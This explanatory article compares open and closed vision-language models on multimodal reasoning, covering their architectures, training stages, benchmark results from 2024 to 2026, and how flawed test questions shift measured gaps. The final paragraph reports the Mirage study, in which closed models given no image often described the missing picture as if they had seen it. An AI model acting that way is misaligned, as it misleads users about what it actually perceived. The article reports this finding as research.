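# Why open vision-language models trail closed ones on multimodal reasoning

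## What is a vision-language model, and what makes one open or closed?

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can photograph a page of physics homework and ask where the mistake is. A model is called open if anyone can download it and closed otherwise. The best-known early models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, reached the public in 2023 and are closed. Researchers released the open models InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA the same year, and Qwen-VL, InternVL, Molmo and Kimi followed. Open models have mostly scored below closed ones on questions that need reasoning as well as recognition. Researchers have proposed many causes for this gap, most of which involve a particular part of the model or a particular step of its training.

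### From image to answer

For example, a bar chart might show that a museum had 10,000 visitors in 2020, 20,000 in 2021, 35,000 in 2022 and 49,000 in 2023. A user asks which year had the largest percentage increase over the year before, and wants only the letter of the answer: A (2021), B (2022) or C (2023). The right answer is A, because attendance rose 100 percent in 2021, 75 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2023.

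*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), one of the simplest models that can take such a question. LLaVA first passes the chart to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. Its encoder, CLIP, learned from many images paired with their captions. CLIP takes the chart at 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and returns a vector for each one.

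The language model cannot yet use these vectors, because it learned to read words. A connector converts them. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix of trainable numbers, W, and the conversion is one multiplication:

$$H = W Z$$

Z contains the encoder's vectors, and H contains the converted vectors, which have the same length as the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors and the vectors for the question's words then form one sequence.

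That sequence goes to the language backbone, the language model inside the vision-language model. LLaVA's backbone is Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. It writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

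Each token x_i depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. If the model writes out the three percentages before it picks a letter, those percentages become part of its input. Intermediate steps written out this way are called a reasoning trace.

The backbone receives only the converted vectors, not the chart. If the encoder's output does not distinguish a bar of 15,000 from one of 20,000, good arithmetic in the backbone will not help. Small print on a chart is very hard to read at 224 pixels. For a follow-up model, LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues switched to a 336-pixel version of CLIP, which divides the image into 576 squares (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). They also tried cutting larger images into tiles, encoding each tile separately and adding a shrunken copy of the whole image.

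### Two stages of training

The encoder and the backbone usually arrive already trained, each on its own data. Developers then join them in two stages, starting with alignment on captions. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues took 595,000 captioned images from the web and asked the model to describe each one briefly. Training adjusted the connector so that the backbone gave the real caption a higher probability. The encoder and backbone stayed frozen, meaning their weights did not change.

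A model trained only on captions can describe a chart but has had little training in following a user's requests about it. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, therefore trains the model on examples that pair an image and a request with a good answer. Few such examples existed in early 2023, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it captions of everyday photographs and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, and it wrote questions and answers as though it had seen the picture. From captions about people loading luggage into a car, for instance, it produced a question about what challenge these people faced. It produced 158,000 examples, of which 58,000 came from conversations, 23,000 were detailed descriptions and 77,000 called for step-by-step reasoning. This cost little, but GPT-4 had no access to details that the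 captions and boxes left out. Training on these examples changed the connector and the whole backbone, while the encoder stayed frozen.

In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a guess that GPT-4's skill with images came mostly from its strong language model. They reused the encoder of an earlier model, BLIP-2, and its Q-Former, a small network that condenses the encoder's output. They trained only one linear layer to connect these to Vicuna. After training on about 5 million captioned images, the model often repeated itself or broke off mid-sentence. To correct this, they added a second stage of training on just 3,500 detailed image descriptions, which the model had drafted and ChatGPT and the researchers had cleaned up. This stage took seven minutes on one chip, and failures on a description task fell from 35 percent to 2 percent. The second-stage requests were all for descriptions,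 so nothing in MiniGPT-4's visual training resembled the museum question.

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a more elaborate connector, the Q-Former. It also began with BLIP-2, but it trained the Q-Former. The Q-Former holds a fixed set of learned query vectors, each of which draws on the encoder's output and returns one vector, so the backbone receives a summary of the image. In InstructBLIP, the Q-Former also takes the user's request as input, so it can extract different features for a question about bar heights than for one about colors. Without that input, the smallest version scored seven points lower on ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

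Dai and colleagues built their instruction data from 26 public datasets, using 13 for training and keeping the other 13 for testing. They wrote 10 to 15 phrasings of the request for each kind of task. They sampled each dataset roughly in proportion to the square root of its size, because sampling them all equally could make the model overfit the smaller datasets (fit their examples too closely) and learn too little from the larger ones.

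| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Q-Former that also reads the request, then a linear layer | BLIP-2's Q-Former, then a linear layer | One linear layer |
| Language backbone | FlanT5 (3 or 11 billion parameters) or Vicuna (7 or 13 billion) | Vicuna | Vicuna |
| Trained in the second stage | Q-Former | Linear layer | Linear layer and backbone |
| Frozen in the second stage | Encoder and backbone | Encoder, Q-Former and backbone | Encoder |
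| Image-text pairs before the second stage | 129 million | About 5 million | 595,000 |
| Instruction data | 13 public datasets, about 1.2 million examples | 3,500 descriptions | 158,000 examples written by GPT-4 |

The figures of 129 million and 1.2 million for InstructBLIP come from Liu and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 paper. The 1.2 million figure must exclude a set of 14 million captioned web images that Dai and colleagues also list for training.

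These models differ in nearly every row of the table, so comparing their scores does not show which difference caused a gap. Liu and colleagues raised this problem when they set out to build LLaVA-1.5, and they addressed it by starting from LLaVA and adding changes step by step: more question-answering data, a two-layer connector, higher resolution, and a larger backbone.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA's design as the minimal template for a vision-language model. It calls the backbone "frozen (or lightly fine-tuned)", which is misleading for the original LLaVA, whose second training stage updated the backbone's weights. The difference matters when asking whether visual training damages a language model, because training cannot damage a backbone whose weights are frozen.

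### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

An "open" model may be only open-weight or fully open. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data and code. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, and the owner discloses neither the weights nor the details of training.

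LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, both from 2023, can be downloaded, but only LLaVA-1.5's training data is fully public. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 558,000 image-text pairs and 665,000 instruction examples. By their count, Qwen-VL used 1.4 billion pairs and 50 million further examples, some of them in-house data that outsiders cannot obtain. Researchers can examine Qwen-VL's weights or train it further, but they cannot repeat its original training with one ingredient removed, as they could with a fully open model. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) used LLaVA-1.5 and the later LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 for its training experiments because both have public data and a fully reproducible training process.

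Even full openness covers the training that joined the encoder and the backbone, but not necessarily how others made those parts. LLaVA's instruction data is public, but a closed model generated it. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

Much less is known about the closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard type of network for language models, that was trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then trained further on human feedback. Citing competition and safety, the report gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) adds that training ended in 2022, followed the same process as for GPT-4, and used both images and text from the internet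 and licensed sources. Outsiders therefore do not know whether GPT-4V has a separate encoder and connector.

Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives more detail about design. The first Gemini models are also Transformers, and Google trained them on text, images, audio and video together from the start. The report lists the kinds of data (web documents, books, code, images, audio and video) and the types of chip. The two smallest models, meant for phones and similar devices, have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. The report's account of architecture and training data gives no parameter count or amount of data for the larger Pro and Ultra models, which are the ones that matter in comparisons with open models.

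Google trained Gemini on images and text jointly, and OpenAI's description of GPT-4V suggests something similar, whereas the open models LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP each consist of an image encoder attached to an already trained language model. This contrast may not explain the whole difference in scores, because the closed models may also differ in size, data and later training, and nobody outside the two companies can change one of these while holding the others fixed. Evidence about causes therefore has to come from experiments on open models or from the answers that closed models give.

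### Perception, reasoning and instruction following

A model can get the museum question wrong in several ways. One is an error in perception, which means getting the information a question needs from the image. Suppose the model reads the 2021 bar as 15,000 instead of 20,000. Attendance then seems to rise by 50 percent in 2021 and by 133 percent in 2022, so the model answers B even though its arithmetic is correct.

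Multimodal reasoning means combining an image, text and knowledge, usually in several steps, to reach an answer that is not directly visible. In *Exploring the Reasoning Abilities of Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe reasoning as going from premises through inferences to a conclusion, with knowledge of the field supplying further premises. In the museum example, the premises are the four bar heights and the meaning of a percentage rise. A model that read every bar correctly but compared the absolute rises (10,000, 15,000 and 14,000) instead of the percentage rises would again answer B.

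A wrong answer on a multiple-choice question can come from misreading the image or from bad reasoning, and a score based only on the letter chosen can't be used to distinguish them. Some tests try to separate the two by using different questions for each. *MME* (2023), for example, has one set of tasks for perception and another for "cognition", where the model must combine what it perceives with knowledge from the backbone. This separates the two only partly, because the model must still read the image correctly to answer a cognition question.

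Instruction following means doing the task as asked, including answering in the required form. A model that replies "Attendance doubled in 2021, the largest rise" has read the chart and reasoned correctly, but a program that looks for a letter may find none and mark the reply wrong. A model can also answer too briefly. When Liu and colleagues showed InstructBLIP a strange picture and asked it to explain in detail whether the picture was unusual, it replied "yes". They blame training prompts that did not make the form of answer clear, and a frozen backbone that could not adapt. When training LLaVA-1.5, they added a request for a single word or phrase to questions that called for short answers.

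### Four recurring tests

Comparisons of open and closed models repeatedly use the same few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests models on college-level questions with images. About fifty students collected its 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images that range from charts and paintings to sheet music and chemical structures. The benchmark is meant to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning together. About 94 percent of the questions are multiple choice, which makes scoring easy but can cause problems with answer format. *PEAR* (October 2026), which still uses MMMU, reports that the standard scoring program could not find a valid answer in a small share of responses, which GPT-4o then judged.

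*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 218 open-ended questions about 200 images. Most require several of six abilities: recognition, reading text, knowledge, spatial awareness, mathematics and writing. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An answer that gives only one of an equation's two solutions gets 0.5. GPT-4's scores vary somewhat from run to run, so *MM-Vet* averages the scores from five runs.

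*InfiMM-Eval* (Han, You and colleagues, 2023) tests open-ended reasoning and gives credit for the steps as well as the conclusion. Under its earlier name, *CORE-MM*, it had 279 questions on 342 images. Of these questions, 181 call for deduction, 49 for finding the most likely explanation of what the image shows, and 49 for analogy. Wang and colleagues say it is the only reasoning test they reviewed that meets their criteria for a good one. Nine of the review's ten authors also worked on InfiMM-Eval, but it is easy to check their objection that neither MMMU nor MM-Vet identifies the type of reasoning a question needs.

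MMStar consists of 1,500 multiple-choice questions screened so that answering them requires the image. Its makers gave questions from existing tests to eight language models without the images, discarded every question that more than two models answered correctly, and reviewed the rest by hand (*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, 2024). According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), the final questions come from six older tests, including 100 questions from MMMU.

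## How large is the gap, and on which tasks?

In January 2024, the best closed model led the best open one by 15 to 34 points out of 100 on three tests of reasoning with images. In comparisons from 2026, the lead ranges from about 1 to about 21 points, depending on the questions and on which open models the testers included. These figures do not form a single trend, because the tests differ in difficulty. A score of 50 is harder to reach on Olympiad problems than on school puzzles, and on a very hard test every model scores close to zero, so any gap looks small. It is safer to compare models within one test, and to follow a gap over time only where researchers have run the same test more than once.

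### The early record

In their January 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues collected scores on InfiMM-Eval, MMMU and MM-Vet. GPT-4V is the only closed model in their tables.

| Model | InfiMM-Eval | MMMU | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (closed) | 74.4 | 55.7 | 67.7 |
| InfiMM-LLaMA-13B | 40.7 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 37.4 | 35.9 | – |
| CogVLM-Chat | 37.2 | 32.1 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
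| InstructBLIP | 28.0 | 35.7 | 26.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | – | 26.8 | 24.4 |

GPT-4V led the best open model by 33.7 points on InfiMM-Eval, 16.6 on MMMU and 14.9 on MM-Vet. The gaps between open models also varied by test. InstructBLIP came within a point of LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU but trailed it by ten points on MM-Vet.

InfiMM-Eval has the widest gap and is also the test designed most specifically for reasoning. GPT-4V scored higher on its high-complexity questions (59.0) than any open model did on its moderate-complexity ones (55.9 at best). GPT-4V led the best open model by 38 points on analogies, 33 on deduction and 25 on finding the most likely explanation.

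One group at ByteDance appears to have made both InfiMM-Eval and its top open model, InfiMM-LLaMA-13B. That could have helped the model, for instance if its developers chose training data with the benchmark's kind of question in mind. But any such help would have narrowed the gap, so it can't explain why the gap exists. Without InfiMM-LLaMA-13B, the best open score would be SPHINX-v2's 39.5, and GPT-4V's lead would grow by about a point. InfiMM-LLaMA-13B also had the best open score on MMMU, which a different group made. The survey's text lists SPHINX-v2, Qwen-VL-Chat and CogVLM-Chat as the top three open models, but its table puts InfiMM-LLaMA-13B above them all.

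MiniGPT-4 has no InfiMM-Eval score above because it is unclear which model the survey's score of 10.4 points belongs to. The survey lists the score under "MiniGPT-v2", a later model, but attaches the reference it uses elsewhere for MiniGPT-4, so either the name or the reference is wrong.

### Perception and cognition on MME

*MME* compared GPT-4V with 29 other models and found less one-sided results. Each image comes with two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. A model's score on a subtask is the percentage of questions it answers correctly plus the percentage of images for which it answers both correctly, so the maximum is 200 and random guessing earns about 75 (50 plus 25). The ten perception subtasks are worth 2,000 points in total, and the four cognition subtasks are worth 800.

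GPT-4V came first on cognition, with 517 points, but tenth on perception, with 1,409. WeMM led on perception, with 1,622.

Refusals explain most of that low rank. GPT-4V would not answer questions about individuals, so it scored 0 out of 200 on recognizing celebrities, while the nine models ahead of it scored between 121 and 179. Removing this subtask for every model moves GPT-4V from tenth to second, 33 points behind WeMM out of a possible 1,800. This correction is incomplete because GPT-4V also declined some questions about art in private collections. It did have a real weakness in identifying where objects are in the picture. It scored 95 on those questions, against 153 for the two best models, and *MME* reports no refusals there.

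Without the celebrity questions, the three models scored about the same on the perception half of the test but far apart on the cognition half. GPT-4V earned 78 percent of the available perception points, LLaVA 77 percent and Qwen-VL-Chat 76 percent. On cognition, GPT-4V earned 65 percent, Qwen-VL-Chat 45 percent and LLaVA 37 percent. Guessing would earn 37.5 percent, so LLaVA did no better than chance.

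The subtask scores leave it unclear whether open models in 2023 trailed GPT-4V only in reasoning or also in perception. GPT-4V's cognition lead came mainly from questions about images of computer code (170 points, against 117.5 for the runner-up) and arithmetic problems (130 against 105). Both tasks require reading text, and GPT-4V was also the best at that. On everyday common sense, it was only two points ahead of WeMM. On translating Chinese text, it scored 75, which is what guessing would earn, while Qwen-VL-Chat scored 147.5. The subtasks on code, arithmetic, translation and reading text have only 20 images each, so a single image can move a score by 10 points.

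### Standings in 2025 and early 2026

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each team may use its own prompts and scoring program. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a toolkit that runs many models through the same procedure, and the team has kept adding results since. Their general leaderboard averages eight tests, including MMMU, MM-Vet and MMStar. In September 2025, a closed model, SenseNova-V6-5-Pro, led with 82.2. The best open model, InternVL3-78B, scored 79.1, less than a point below GPT-5 at 79.9.

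MMMU and MM-Vet also appear in the survey by Wang and colleagues, so it is possible to follow the gap on those two tests.

| Test | Date | Best closed | Best open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | January 2024 | 55.7 (GPT-4V) | 39.1 (InfiMM-LLaMA-13B) | 16.6 |
| MMMU | September 2025 | 81.8 (GPT-5) | 72.2 (InternVL3-78B) | 9.6 |
| MM-Vet | January 2024 | 67.7 (GPT-4V) | 52.8 (CogVLM-Chat) | 14.9 |
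| MM-Vet | September 2025 | 89.4 (SenseNova-V6-5-Pro) | 81.1 (InternVL3-38B) | 8.3 |

The 2025 rows cover only the ten models with the best overall averages, so they could omit an open model that did well on just one test. The version of GPT-4 that grades MM-Vet may also have changed in between.

Open and closed models both improved a great deal in this period, and whether the gap between them narrowed depends on how one measures it. On both tests it shrank by about seven points, and the open models of 2025 scored far above the GPT-4V of 2023. But a gap in points tends to shrink as scores approach 100, and the ratio of open-model errors to closed-model errors rose. On MMMU, the best open model made 1.4 times as many errors as the best closed one in January 2024 and 1.5 times as many in September 2025. On MM-Vet, the ratio of lost points rose from about 1.5 to 1.8.

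The gap was wider on reasoning. Duan and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for six tests, mostly of mathematics and puzzles. In November 2025, ByteDance's closed Seed1.5-VL led with 73.3, followed by GPT-5 (72.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.5). The best model they label open-source, RBDash-v2.0-Thinking, scored 64.8, or 8.5 points less than Seed1.5-VL. They cite no release for RBDash, so its openness is less certain than that of the InternVL models. The next candidate for best open model, Logics-Thinking-32B, scored 60.8.

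The closed models' lead varied widely across the six tests. RBDash trailed the best closed model by 4.6 points on MathVista, where several models exceed 80 percent. It trailed by 12.1 points on MathVision and by 14 on DynaMath, where only a few models answer more than half the questions correctly. Adding an easier or harder test can therefore change the average gap.

In February 2026, the same team published results on questions it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. The gap nearly disappeared on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, 65.4. ByteDance's closed Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (63.2) and the open Kimi-K2.5 (63.1) were practically tied.

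The average overstates how close the models are in reasoning, since one of its five parts measures creative tasks such as writing a travel journal from pictures. On the reasoning part alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Qwen3.5-397B by 2.5 points and Kimi-K2.5 by 8.1. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 scored only 45.6 on reasoning, below the 51.9 of Step3-VL-10B, an open model with 10 billion parameters. The questions may suit some models' training much better than others', or GPT-5.4 may have run with little time to reason. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the questions are private.

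### Puzzles, Olympiad problems and everyday scenes

Closed models had a much larger lead on three other tests from 2026. All three require a model to get much of its evidence from the images, and none mainly tests factual recall.

*Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 701 multiple-choice questions from primary-school exams in Zambia and India, with results up to January 2026. A typical question shows a row of shapes and asks which one does not belong, or which shape completes a pattern. The questions contain very little text, and the images are unedited black-and-white scans with photocopying flaws. Gemini 3.0 Flash got 78 percent right and Gemini 3.0 Pro 76 percent. The best open model, Kimi-K2.5, got 60 percent, and the next best, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL, got about 45 percent. Guessing would get 25 percent. Three adults independently agreed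 on the answer to 94 percent of the questions.

The gap is thus 18 points with Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and about 33 without it. This difference matters when interpreting other tests, because many leave out the largest open models, which are expensive to run.

Olympiad problems with several images produced a similar gap. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether models can combine evidence from different pictures, such as a diagram of an experiment and a graph of its results. It contains over 1,000 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with about three images each. Gemini 3 Pro solved 50.5 percent, about 15 points more than the best open models. GPT-4o, an older closed model, was only slightly ahead of those open models. On a sample of 52 problems, human experts solved more than 80 percent and Gemini 3 Pro solved 48 percent.

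The widest gap, 20.8 points, is on VisReason, a set of 1,505 questions introduced in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026). The questions come from websites and Chinese civil service exams, and annotators removed those that need outside knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.5, the best open model (Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking) scored 26.7, and humans scored 71.4.

| Category | Humans | Gemini 3 Pro | Best open model | Gap between models |
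|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining clues in a scene | 74.8 | 68.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| Finding an object and marking it with a box | 81.7 | 44.2 | 7.1 | 37.1 |
| Counting patterns | 66.9 | 50.0 | 19.6 | 30.4 |
| Working out where a photo was taken | 80.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Sudoku | 45.6 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| Board games | 56.9 | 51.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 |
| Deduction | 78.1 | 53.7 | 45.2 | 8.5 |
| Three-dimensional space | 71.6 | 43.9 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
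| Inferring a rule from examples | 80.6 | 53.1 | 46.2 | 6.9 |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 77.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The gap is small for spotting differences between pictures, but both models almost always failed at that task. Among the other tasks, the gap is smallest for those involving deduction, rules and space, and largest for those where a model must find, count or piece together details in a crowded picture. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that open models see well and only reason poorly.

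Much of the 20.8-point gap is specific to Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 35.5, which is 8.8 points above the best open model, and it did worse than that model on three-dimensional space and on inferring rules. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model writes before it answers. Changing the effort from low to high raised the smaller GPT-5-mini's score from 28.1 to 33.2, so the closed models would probably lead by more at full effort. But the paper did not test Kimi-K2.5 or Qwen3.5-397B, either of which might have reduced the gap.

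### The gap by type of task

*MMGist* (2026) has the most detailed breakdown of recent models. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues took 23,250 questions from 18 existing tests and removed those that models could answer without the image, those that nearly all models got right, and those with faulty answers or wording. This left 7,262 questions of seven types. In June 2026 they reported results for 27 models: ten closed, eight open with about 10 billion parameters or more, and nine smaller open models. The table compares the larger open models' average with the closed models' average, and the best open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the best closed one, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

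| Type of task | Larger open models, average | Closed models, average | Difference | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 38.7 | 55.2 | 16.5 | 53.1 | 70.2 | 17.1 |
| Science and mathematics | 37.6 | 48.0 | 10.4 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 6.9 |
| Medicine | 31.1 | 41.1 | 10.0 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 15.0 |
| Visual perception | 51.7 | 60.4 | 8.7 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 13.7 |
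| Visual logic | 22.4 | 29.5 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 40.4 | 8.9 |
| Diagrams and reading text | 58.8 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 65.4 | 82.3 | 16.9 |
| Spatial understanding | 64.8 | 67.7 | 2.9 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 2.5 |
| Average of the seven | 43.6 | 52.1 | 8.5 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 11.6 |

"Expert knowledge" here means the remaining questions from MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro. Spatial questions are about, for example, how many objects there are or where they are relative to each other.

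Yuan and colleagues conclude from the averages that the gap has moved from perception to expertise. They argue that open models have nearly caught up in extracting what is visible but fall behind when they must combine it with specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. The first difference column supports this conclusion, but the last supports it only partly. There, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the best open model by almost as much on diagrams and reading text as on expert knowledge, and by 13.7 points on perception.

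This doesn't show in the averages because the closed models are so mixed. They include small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 33.6 on diagrams, below all the larger open models. The best closed model on diagrams from outside Google is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, which scored 68.7, only 3.3 points above the best open model. As on VisReason, much of the closed models' apparent lead in perception comes from Gemini.

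Closed models' lead in expert knowledge is more general. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, beats GPT-5 overall by 55.2 to 51.4, and is ahead by 13.6 points on spatial tasks, 8.2 on science and mathematics, 6.8 on diagrams, 5.7 on visual logic and 3.2 on perception. GPT-5 leads only on expert knowledge, by 7.8 points, and on medicine, by 3.6. Qwen3.6-Plus, a closed model from the same company as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also has its largest lead over the open model on expert knowledge, at 11.3 points, and its smallest on spatial tasks, at 2.1.

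The 7.1-point gap between the averages on visual logic understates the relative difference, because all the models score low on these puzzles and the best reaches only 40.4. The larger open models score 76 percent as high as the closed ones on visual logic, about the same as on medicine (76 percent) and on science and mathematics (78 percent), and far below the 96 percent on spatial tasks.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also outscored seven of the ten closed models overall. The closed models with adjustable effort ran at a medium setting, which may have lowered GPT-5's score. Yuan and colleagues also tried a high setting for five closed models, including GPT-5, and their average rose from 52.6 to 53.9. A 1.3-point gain would not be enough for GPT-5 to overtake the open model. The 11.6-point gap probably overstates how far open models as a whole were behind, because the largest open model in the comparison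 has 38 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-397B, which came within about a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Duan and colleagues' private questions, was not among the 27 models tested.

### The newest results

By late 2026, developers had replaced most of these models with newer ones. On 6 November 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis published *VIALS-AA*, with results on 161 tasks that use scientific images. In one task, a model must find a numbered protein spot in a photograph of a gel and estimate the protein's weight from the scale at the side. Models can run code and crop or enlarge the image. Each model tries every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right.

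Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64 percent, GPT-6 Astra 63 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45 percent. Google no longer has a clear lead over the other closed models here, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also reached 61 percent. The 18-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro comes almost entirely from consistency. Both models solved around three quarters of the tasks at least once, so a test that counted the best of several attempts would show almost no gap. But GPT-6 Astra gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on roughly one task in eight, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on nearly one in three.

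This result is evidence of a gap between open and closed models only if Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, which is uncertain. Its predecessor, Kimi-K2.5, is open-weight, but developers do not always release the weights of every model in a family. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but offers Qwen3.6-Plus only as a closed service.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released Molmo 3 on 3 December 2026 in two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The announcement, *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026), describes a family of models with open weights, data and code. Anyone can download the weights under a license that permits commercial use. The training code was still missing a day or two later, according to the Chinese news report *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (智东西, 2026), so Molmo 3 was not yet fully open in the strict sense.

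Ai2 compared the models on 13 abilities, most of them new to the Molmo family and related to three-dimensional space. 智东西 reports that the 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 13 and beat Qwen3.8-27B, a larger open model, on all of them. It also beat Gemini 4 Argon on two tasks, judging how far away a marked point is and judging which way the surface there faces. Among the vision-language models Ai2 tried, it scored highest on tests of finding the same point in pictures taken from different angles.

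This is a real lead for a small open model, but it has limits. Ai2 ran the comparison itself and built the tests that use several viewpoints. It also trained Molmo 3 on data for these new tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how much similar data GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have seen. Ai2's claims are also more modest for question answering. In passages quoted in らぼまる's *Molmo 3、公開 深度・法線予測でGemini 4 Argonを上回る* (2026), a Japanese news report, Ai2 says that Molmo 3 leads general-purpose open-weight models on average in spatial question answering, but makes no such claim there about closed models. Judging the distance to a point is perception in the narrow sense and takes few reasoning steps. An open model's success at it fits the small spatial gap that Yuan and colleagues found in June, but does not show that open models have caught up on questions that need expert knowledge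 or long reasoning.

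## How much of the gap comes from the tests?

Flawed questions explain little of the gap, and overall they probably make it look smaller than it is. When Yuan and colleagues removed flawed questions from 18 tests to make MMGist, the closed models' average lead over the larger open ones rose from 6.8 to 8.6 points. The size of the gap depends more on which models are compared, ranging from 6 to 14 points within the same MMGist results.

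### How a flaw changes a gap

The gap on a whole test is an average of the gaps on its different kinds of question:

$$G = \sum_k w_k G_k$$

Here w_k is the share of questions of kind k, and G_k is the closed model's score on them minus the open model's. Flawed questions narrow the measured gap if the closed model's lead is smaller on them than on sound questions, and widen it if the lead is larger.

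Open and closed models score about the same on saturated questions, which nearly every model gets right. If half of a test is saturated, a 20-point gap on the other half becomes 10 points overall. This makes whichever side is behind, usually the open models, look closer than it is on the unsaturated questions.

Wrong answer keys also tend to help the weaker model. Suppose a question has four options and its key is wrong. A model that finds the true answer with probability a gets no credit for it. It gets credit only if it errs and happens to pick the option in the key, which has probability (1 − a)/3 if its errors are random. If a share f of the keys is wrong, a true gap G becomes:

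$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,G - f\,\frac{G}{3} = \left(1 - \frac{4f}{3}\right) G$$

With 9 percent of the answer keys wrong, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 8.8 points, unless a model had memorized the wrong keys. Questions that have several defensible answers but only one in the key mostly add noise, and it is unknown whether they favor open or closed models.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on MMStar, whose makers had screened its questions by hand. On 134 of the 1,500 questions (about 9 percent), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the one in the key. Some of these keys may still be right, because models often make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases.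 Until people check the 134 questions, a lead of one or two points on MMStar is weak evidence that one model is better.

Questions that can be answered without the image favor the model with more knowledge and better language skills. In early 2024, GPT-4V had that advantage over the smaller LLaVA-1.5. On MMMU, a multimodal benchmark, GPT-4V scored 53.6 with images and 45.1 without them, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.4 and 29.9, according to *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*. GPT-4V led by 19 points with images and by 15 without them, so most of its lead did not depend on the images.

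Closed models can still answer many test questions without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six tests, and four closed models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. The models often described the missing picture as if they had seen it. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the prompt said there was no image and asked for a guess, so a check that asks models to guess can undercount the questions they can answer without images. Asadi and colleagues did not test any open vision-language models, so their results do not show whether open or closed models now gain more from such questions.

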